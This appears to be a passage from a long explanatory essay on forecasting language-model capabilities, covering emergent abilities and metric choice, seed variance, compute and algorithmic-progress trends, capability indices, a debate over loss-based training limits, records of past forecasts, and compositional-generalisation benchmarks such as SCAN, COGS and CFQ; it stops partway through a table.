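"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. On arithmetic with the GPT-3 family, the jump became a smooth improvement when the paper counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

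This helps less with a bet on an all-or-nothing result, because the terms of the bet fix the metric. A forecaster can still predict *p* from small models and convert it to accuracy at the end. The conversion is rough because tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss improve on six BIG-Bench tasks while the usual scores stayed near chance, but they pointed out that this did not let them predict when the scores would start to rise.

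Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight of these improved from the start. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2. This threshold depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it does not carry over to other model families. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the jump remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

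The Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities, did improve before the break, but it can improve without any progress on the task. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random with full confidence averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer.

Results can also vary by chance between training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The proportion of successes rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The split remained with a continuous measure of error. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so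 a jump in their results may depend partly on which seeds they used.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when a jump happens. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The jump came at different points in training and coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much weight each earlier token gets. Copying the patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it recovered most of the improvement. The models were small and the tasks simple, but the experiment is good evidence that some jumps reflect a real change in the model.

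The choice of metric probably accounts for many of the published jumps, but a smoother metric may not remove all of them. When runs split into two groups, a single predicted score is misleading. If a planned model has a 70% chance of scoring 80% and a 30% chance of scoring 10%, the average is 59%, a score that neither group gets. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the chance of success and the score of a successful run separately.

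### Scores that fall and then recover

Inverse scaling is even more awkward, because small runs may show performance clearly falling as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest launched in 2022 to find tasks on which larger models did worse. In one of the winning entries, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, someone might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happen to win. Taking it was still a bad decision, but in the worked examples in the prompt, every good bet pays off and every bad one loses. A model can therefore match all the examples by judging the outcome instead of the odds, and larger models judged by the outcome more often.

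OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows that accuracy on this task fell as earlier models got larger, but that GPT-4 got almost everything right. A forecaster who extended the decline would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse than the earlier models. Researchers call a fall followed by a recovery U-shaped scaling.

Averaging over seeds can also produce such a curve. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size in which average accuracy fell as models grew, although the average among successful runs did not. The larger models in those ranges were succeeding less often. A falling score is therefore a weak basis for predicting that a much larger model will fail. (Whether it counts against the scaling hypothesis is a different question.)

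### Why the direct forecasts still worked

Differences in training data partly explain why Krajewski and colleagues' direct forecasts missed by only 2 points on average over 12 benchmarks, even though only 39% of tasks showed smooth curves. The models used for those forecasts shared one data mix and one training recipe, whereas Gadre's team trained models on several collections of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data.

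Lourie, Hu and Cho found that most tasks lacked a smooth curve even when the training and validation text stayed the same, so controlled data can't be the whole explanation. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Krajewski and colleagues picked popular benchmarks and left out runs that scored close to chance, while Gadre's 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench. Krajewski and colleagues warn that results on mixed tests like BIG-Bench can look step-like.

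The two studies also tested curves differently. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to at most 6.7 times more compute, while Lourie, Hu and Cho judged the shape of each trend over the whole range of models, without extrapolating. A score may closely follow a simple formula over a sevenfold increase in compute even if it bends somewhere over a thousandfold increase. So the success of the direct forecasts is a reason to trust short extrapolations on familiar benchmarks with controlled data, but it is weak evidence about forecasts for an unfamiliar task several years away.

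Some of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models rather than the task. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). When they kept the best of 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not recover a reliable scaling law even for loss. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are particularly sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The experiment measured loss, not task scores, but a task forecast based on those losses would have the same problem.

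### Learning the shape from other training runs

If no formula fits every task, a forecaster could try to learn the shapes of the curves from past runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to do this. Its training data came from 144 runs covering six model sizes and 24 sets of training text, with scores on 66 tasks at many checkpoints. NeuNeu takes the task scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the new model gives to individual tokens of a validation text, then predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

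On runs outside its training data, NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Logistic scaling laws, which use the same S-curve from loss to accuracy as the ladder, were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. A real forecaster would have to predict that loss too, so the comparison favors the S-curve. About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network on the earlier scores, and about 10% from the token probabilities. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the actual score 77.6% of the time, which is close enough to be useful to someone who needs a probability.

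The gains varied a lot by task. NeuNeu's average error on HellaSwag was 0.5 points, against 4.0 for the logistic curves, but on BoolQ it was 5.3, against 6.5. NeuNeu was still more accurate on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training. However, the 66 tasks appear to be the 57 MMLU subjects plus nine other benchmarks, so most of the 13 were probably very similar to tasks in the training data, which makes the result less impressive.

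NeuNeu also can't forecast a run before it begins. It needs data from the first fifth of the run, so it can extrapolate by at most a factor of five in compute. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, but their results suggest that some tasks look irregular only because the formulas are too rigid.

### Checks to make before trusting a forecast

A developer can make all of these checks. An outsider who has only published scores can make the first and last, and sometimes the one on prompts.

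- Plot every model's score before fitting anything. If the scores are still at chance, or the models' losses cover only a narrow range, there is no trend to extend yet.
- Try more hyperparameters on the smallest models and see whether the scatter shrinks.
- Train several seeds at one or two small sizes. If the results fall into two groups, forecast the chance of success separately from the score.
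- Change the prompt, the answer format and the validation text one at a time. A trend that disappears when one of them changes holds only for the original set-up.
- Score the same outputs with a continuous metric, and on multiple-choice tests look at the probability of the most tempting wrong answer. If it is rising faster than the right answer's, accuracy may be about to fall.
- Plot easy and hard questions separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that combining them can create an apparent threshold that neither group shows.
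- Hold back the largest models and check how well the fitted curve predicts them.

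## Projecting several years ahead from published scores

Forecasters outside the laboratories can't train a series of small models of increasing size, and a curve of score against compute doesn't show when AI will reach a given score. To forecast the date, they usually estimate how fast training compute is growing, add the gains from better methods, convert the total into a score, and put a range around the answer. The gains from better methods have recently been the hardest part to get right.

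### Turning years into compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a jump of *J* times takes this many years:

$$t = \frac{\ln J}{\ln g}$$

The longest extrapolation in Krajewski and colleagues' test of direct forecasts was a 6.7-fold increase in compute, which takes about 14 months if compute grows fivefold a year. The table shows this extrapolation and the longer ones from other developers' forecasts in years.

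| Jump in compute | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 times (Krajewski and colleagues) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 200 times (the 13-billion ladder forecast) | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times (GPT-4 on HumanEval) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 3,800 times (Llama 3 405B on ARC Challenge) | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

A bet with a three-year deadline needs a 125-fold extrapolation at the central rate, far beyond the range of the most thorough test.

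Compute growth may also slow. Part of the growth came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, compute would grow by about 3.6 times a year, and a 6.7-fold jump would take 18 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

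A more serious problem is that the best models may no longer be the ones that used the most compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures. That total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a reply to the post notes that the very largest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025, so some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute of a model from the year before. A forecast that extrapolated the compute trend would have greatly overestimated how much they used.

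### Adding the gains from better methods

Forecasters often treat better algorithms as if they were extra compute. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year, so if physical compute grows 5 times a year, "effective" compute would grow about 5 × 2.8, or 14 times a year.

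The interval around eight months runs from 2 to 22 months, so a year of better algorithms could have the same effect as multiplying compute by anything from 1.5 to 64. That uncertainty matters far more than whether physical compute grows 4 or 6 times a year. The rate of algorithmic progress could also change. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

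These estimates mostly concern pretraining and leave out what developers do afterwards. thezvi notes that OpenAI's published losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them must have come from post-training and reasoning.

### Mapping compute to a score with other people's models

The third step needs a curve, and an outsider can fit one to models that other people have trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this with about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They began with a table of models and their scores on standard benchmarks. Because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, they could compress each model's scores into a few numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages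 that capture most of the variation. They then fitted two relationships:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \text{Score} \approx \frac{h}{1+e^{-(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)}}$$

*S* is the model's set of capability numbers, *C* is its training compute and *f* is its family, such as Llama. Each family has its own constants θ and ν because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The second relationship is an S-curve that links capability to the score on a particular task, and it is the same for every family. A forecaster can therefore combine models with different training data, which would otherwise fall on different curves. Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

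Forecasting several years ahead is difficult because nobody knows the values of θ and ν for a family that does not exist yet. Assuming that it will resemble current families means assuming that methods will stop improving.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a different question: with a given amount of pretraining compute, what is the best score that anyone can reach after post-training? They used scores from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 or so that they evaluated themselves. Instead of the average score at each level of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, using this curve:

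$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta \log_{10} C)}}$$

The constant *y*₀ is the score at very low compute, *L* is the most that compute can add, and *a* and β set where and how steeply the curve rises. Using 98% instead of the best score keeps one outlier from moving the boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundary was 83% on IFEval (following precise instructions), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

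To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models exceeded the boundary too often on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

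This test is easier to pass than it sounds. If the boundary were far too high, 100% of new models would fall below it and the error would still be only 2 points, so coverage can show a large error only when the boundary is too low. A baseline that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. Zhang and colleagues also report a second measure, which penalises distance from the boundary and was stable on the same four benchmarks. Most of the later periods lasted only three months, and the test covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it provides little evidence about larger models several years away.

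In a longer check, though, on every test except MATH, the boundaries fitted to the older leaderboard data still lay above almost all of the additional models, which ran to March 2026. The method looks useful for a bet about the best score at a *fixed* amount of compute on a test like MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

### Why the same compute now gives different scores

The MATH results show how far post-training can shift the relationship. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. That score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Developers may have trained the later models on more text, which would have taken more compute.

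The difference between the two tests makes sense because, before post-training, models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH. Reinforcement learning helps a lot with problems that have checkable answers. The compute trend is therefore probably too pessimistic for any test whose practice problems developers could easily generate and mark automatically.

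Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers can train on similar questions, which can make scores rise faster than the underlying ability. In a few cases, the test questions get into the training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores implied, but among 90 models the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues say a modest effect remains possible.

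An agent's score can depend as much on the effort put into running the test as on the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting agents' scores and backtested them by hiding the later results and predicting them from the earlier ones. Some methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either a principal component like Ruan and colleagues' or a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then the score from Elo.

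Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast scores for the beginning of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It predicted 54% for agents with a basic set-up and 87% for the best ones, and attributed the difference to optimising the prompts, the tools and the software around the model. That 33-point difference is larger than most errors in this kind of forecasting. The best published score at the beginning of 2026 was about 81%, so the higher forecast was slightly too optimistic.

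### Capability indices and time horizons

If compute predicts capability badly, a forecaster can instead extend a trend in capability itself. A single benchmark is a poor basis for this because models soon approach its maximum score. Understanding AI traces MMLU scores from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1's 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, but a straight line through the early scores would soon have passed 100%.

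An index avoids this by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *m* gets an ability θ, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

$$\text{Score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(\theta_m - D_b)}}$$

A program fits all of these numbers together so that the predicted scores match the published ones as closely as possible. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this puts models and benchmarks on the same scale even when no model has taken every test. As models approach the maximum score on old benchmarks, researchers can add hard new ones without interrupting the trend.

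Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The estimate depends somewhat on the method, and Ivanov cites an Epoch figure of 16.6 points a year.

Suppose the best model scores 40% on a test with slope α = 0.1, and a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 75%. On the curve above, that increase takes about 15 index points.

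| Index growth | Score after one year | Score after two years | Time to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 55% | 69% | 30 months |
| 14 points a year | 73% | 92% | 13 months |
| 16.6 points a year | 78% | 95% | 11 months |

A forecaster who gave the slow rate a 25% chance and the other two rates a combined 75% would estimate about a 75% chance that the score reaches 75% within 18 months. The forecaster should lower that estimate somewhat, because a particular test may not follow the index at all.

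The table includes the slow rate because trends in capability change. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in one two-year period as in the two years before it, with the break in April 2024. Someone extending the earlier trend that spring would have predicted about half the progress that followed. Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently when reasoning models arrived.

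METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a unit that is easier to picture, the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, then run AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, they fit a curve of success rate against the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour.

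Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year more recently. Going from one hour to a month of full-time work (roughly 167 hours) would take 4.7 years at the earlier rate and 2.2 at the later one. The ECI shows the same acceleration, but it isn't independent evidence, because both measures lean towards the kinds of task that developers train for. Neither helps much in forecasting a specific ability, such as putting the right hat on the right animal, unless the forecaster can connect the general trend to that task.

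### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed going back to loss as the common yardstick, mainly for safety. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The reasons for using perplexity this way are also reasons to forecast with it. It covers many abilities in one number, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

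It is less helpful for predicting which specific capabilities will appear. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission about the next ones: "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Davidmanheim also points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token, so directly comparing the companies on that measure would be misleading.

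Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's test losses. The table pairs some of them with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reported them. Anthropic measured the losses on its own test data, so their levels can't be compared with OpenAI's.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130.0 |
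| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss tracks capability fairly well among the 2026 models, though the August model has both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5. Between the two Sonnets, released about eight months apart, the index rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum for its capability but not a maximum. For a bettor, a low loss is therefore decent evidence that a model will be strong, while a high loss is much weaker evidence that it won't be.

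Cotra and Denain's analysis found no acceleration in the ECI as large as the recent acceleration in the fall of OpenAI's loss, according to 机器之心. A forecast that applied the earlier relationship between loss and capability to the faster fall in loss would have overestimated capability gains.

Kaplan also objects that a cap on loss would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, and that they could make their measured loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity but "can be arbitrarily capable". If developers adopted such a cap, outsiders would have good reason to trust published losses less.

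Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same loss still gain about 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The estimate hardly changes whether loss is measured on code, web text or other data. This supports including loss in the forecast, with a separate allowance for what happens after pretraining.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for the next four years. They did badly on MMLU, as already described, and worse on MATH. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022. At the end of that month, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%.

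The forecasters mostly failed to predict the gains from specialized training and from sampling many answers per problem. Google built Minerva from PaLM, which scored 8.8% on MATH, so the forecast was quite reasonable for what scale alone would do. Google then trained PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text, which raised the score to 33.6% with a single answer per problem. Letting the model answer each problem many times and choose the most common answer added the rest of the gain.

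In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and to experts in AI and other fields. When the institute reviewed the results in 2025, it calculated the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. For MATH, superforecasters had given 9.3% and domain experts 21.4%. For MMLU the figures were 7.2% and 25%, and for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, 20.1% and 43.5%. Superforecasters had also put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at only 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

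Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made forecasts on the same Olympiad question. They disagreed about whether AI progress would be gradual, and wanted a near-term event on which their predictions differed. In February 2022 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

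| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 (the same) | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| Best MMLU score, June 2023 (the same) | 63.4% | 86.4% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters) | 2.3% chance | Happened |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (domain experts) | 8.6% chance | Happened |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Christiano) | 8% chance | Happened |
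| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Yudkowsky) | At least 16% chance | Happened |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, start of 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 87% | About 81% |

Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so both thought it was unlikely. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, but one event is only weak evidence for choosing between them.

A wider range is easier to justify from these misses than a blanket shift towards earlier dates. Expecting faster progress than the trend suggests would have helped with mathematics, but the misses are far from independent. Most involve mathematics or exam questions in the same few years, and the same advances (training on worked solutions, then reinforcement learning) explain several of them. Progress on SWE-bench was slightly slower than forecast. Progress was also slower than Steinhardt's forecasters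 expected on one of their original questions, about image classifiers that resist deliberately misleading inputs.

Scores can now pass a forecast's threshold very quickly. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions meant to stay difficult after tests like MMLU had become too easy. The best score then was 8%. By November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model was allowed to use tools, which accounts for some of the rise, but the average gain was still 3 points a month. At that speed, a laboratory that postpones a release by three months can lower the best score on a given date by about 9 points, enough to decide many bets. The exam also has a revised version with 1,000 questions, so a forecast that names only "Humanity's Last Exam" is now ambiguous.

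## Testing compositional generalisation in language models

A forecast about compositional generalisation needs its own test, in which the model has learned every part and only the combination is new. Researchers have built such tests for language models since 2017. Within about five years, new methods had solved the best-known early tests, but these methods gave the models a lot of help. By then, the models had also been trained on so much text that it was no longer clear which combinations were new to them.

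### Where the idea comes from

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published an influential argument that neural networks are poor models of the mind. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard the second sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this connection systematicity. Memorising a list of sentences and their meanings would not produce it, so they argued that people must build meanings from parts by rule, whereas neural networks only learn associations. Vitor made a similar complaint about DALL-E 2.

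Researchers have since used "compositional" to mean several things. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separates five properties that a test could measure.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Recombining known parts and rules | Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat" |
| Productivity | Handling longer inputs than any seen before | From "Emma knows that Noah left" to "Lucas knows that Emma knows that Noah left" |
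| Substitutivity | Treating synonyms alike | Replacing "sofa" with "couch" leaves the meaning of a sentence unchanged |
| Localism | Working out the smaller parts first | 14 − (2 + 3) gives the same result as 14 − 5 |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying a rule even to its exceptions | A child says "goed" instead of "went" |

The last property, overgeneralisation, is unusual because the evidence for it is a mistake. A child who says "goed" has probably not heard it from an adult, so the child must have learned a rule for forming the past tense. Localism suits arithmetic better than ordinary language, where the meaning of a phrase often depends on the rest of the sentence.

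A model can have some of these properties without the others. Most tests that people cite in arguments about scaling measure systematicity, productivity or a mixture of the two.

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a model must translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has only 13 words and six actions, and every command has exactly one correct translation.

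SCAN tests composition through the way the researcher divides the commands between training and testing. Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on several such splits.

| What the test commands had in common | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a random 20% of all commands) | 99.8% |
| They needed 24 to 48 actions, when training stopped at 22 | 20.8% |
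| They used "turn left" in combinations, when training showed it only alone | 90.3% |
| They used "jump" in combinations, when training showed it only alone | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, a network that had seen "run", "run twice" and "jump" could not carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because, although the networks had seen that phrase only by itself, they had seen the turning action in many other commands, such as "walk left".

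With eight different "jump" combinations in training, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the networks did generalise, but gradually and from many examples, whereas a person who had learned the rule for "twice" would need only the meaning of "jump" to understand "jump twice".

The length split does not test length alone. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the split's test commands contain a phrase like "walk around left thrice". That phrase alone takes 24 actions, more than any training command requires, so it never appears in training. A model may therefore fail because of the length, the unfamiliar phrase, or both.

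### COGS and CFQ

SCAN's language is tiny, so later tests moved closer to real English. In Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020), a model turns a sentence into a logical formula for who did what to whom. The training set might contain "A hedgehog ate the cake" but no sentence in which a hedgehog is the object of a verb. The test set includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". COGS tests 21 kinds of gap like this one, with 1,000 sentences for each. Some of the gaps concern productivity, with clauses nested at most two deep in training and three to twelve deep in the test.

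Kim and Linzen trained small networks from scratch, with about 10 million parameters each. The networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16% to 35% on the gaps. They found new sentence structures harder than familiar words in new positions. Accuracy on the gaps had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across training runs that differed only in random seed, so a single run would have been unreliable.

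COGS tests gaps that its designers chose by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead measured how new the combinations were. Their test, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which the model translates into database queries. Suppose the training set has "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". A good test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", because it has the same parts in a new arrangement. A program generates every question from a fixed set of rules and records which rules it used, so Keysers and colleagues know exactly which parts ("atoms") and combinations ("compounds") each question contains. They compare the training and test sets with this formula:

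$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ is its share in the test set. *D* is 0 if the two sets have identical proportions and 1 if they have nothing in common. α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes *D* for compounds depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all.

For example, suppose two compounds each make up half of a test set, and the training set contains the first but not the second. If the first also makes up half of the training set, *D* is 0.50. If it makes up a tenth, *D* rises only to 0.57, whereas it would rise to 0.78 if α were 0.5.

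Keysers and colleagues then searched for splits with as much compound divergence as possible (about 0.7) while keeping atom divergence at 0.02 or less. All three of their network designs scored above 97% on a random split but averaged between 15% and 19% on the high-divergence splits. Across many other splits, compound divergence also predicted accuracy much better than differences in length did.

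*-CFQ* (2020) used extended versions of CFQ and found that accuracy kept improving with more training data of the same kind, but compositional generalisation remained difficult at every training size.

### What later methods achieved

These scores are out of date. They came from tiny networks trained only on the test's own training set. Large pretrained models scored far higher once researchers found the right way to prompt them.

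| Test | Best original score | Later score with a prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | 20.8% | 99.7% |
| COGS, new combinations | 35% | 99.2% |
| CFQ, high-divergence splits | 19% | 95% |

The SCAN result comes from Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had a GPT-3 model, code-davinci-002, break each command into simpler ones and then translate these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt each time. For "look around right thrice", it translated "look right", then "look around right", then the whole command. The prompts contained eight examples of breaking up a command and 14 of translating one.

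The same model scored 16.2% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show the reasoning but the model doesn't first split up the command. That difference is some evidence that the model had not simply memorised SCAN's answers, which had been public for years. But the 14 examples were meant to cover the meaning of every word in the language, and the other eight showed how to split up a command, so Zhou and colleagues had supplied much of the structure that SCAN was meant to make a model discover.

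*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the other two tests. Real sentences are harder to take apart because the translation of a phrase can depend on the words around it. In CFQ, "a art director" (the generated questions are not always grammatical) translates to different code in a question about who art-directed a film than in a question about someone's job. The extended method therefore parsed each sentence grammatically and picked worked examples to match its parts.

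Drozdov and colleagues also used a simpler, equivalent output format for COGS, so the rise from 35% to 99.2% isn't a like-for-like comparison. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of COGS's original format strongly affected scores, so some of the early failures may have had little to do with meaning.

Training can also teach composition directly. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a changing stream of small compositional tasks, so that it practised combining elements instead of learning one fixed language. They concluded that the network reached human-like systematicity and that this answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The result is good evidence that a neural network can be systematic, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training on web text makes one so, which is the question that matters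 for the scaling hypothesis.

### The compositionality gap

A pretrained model might fail a two-part question because it doesn't know one of the facts. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues proposed a measure that removes most such cases. They asked two-hop questions, in which the answer to one question is needed for the next. To say when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, a model has to get from the book to John Boyne and from John Boyne to 1971. The compositionality gap is the share of failures among the questions for which the model knows both facts:

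$$\text{Gap} = \frac{\text{both single facts right, combined question wrong}}{\text{both single facts right}}$$

Here are ten invented questions:

| Questions | First fact | Second fact | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | Right | Right |
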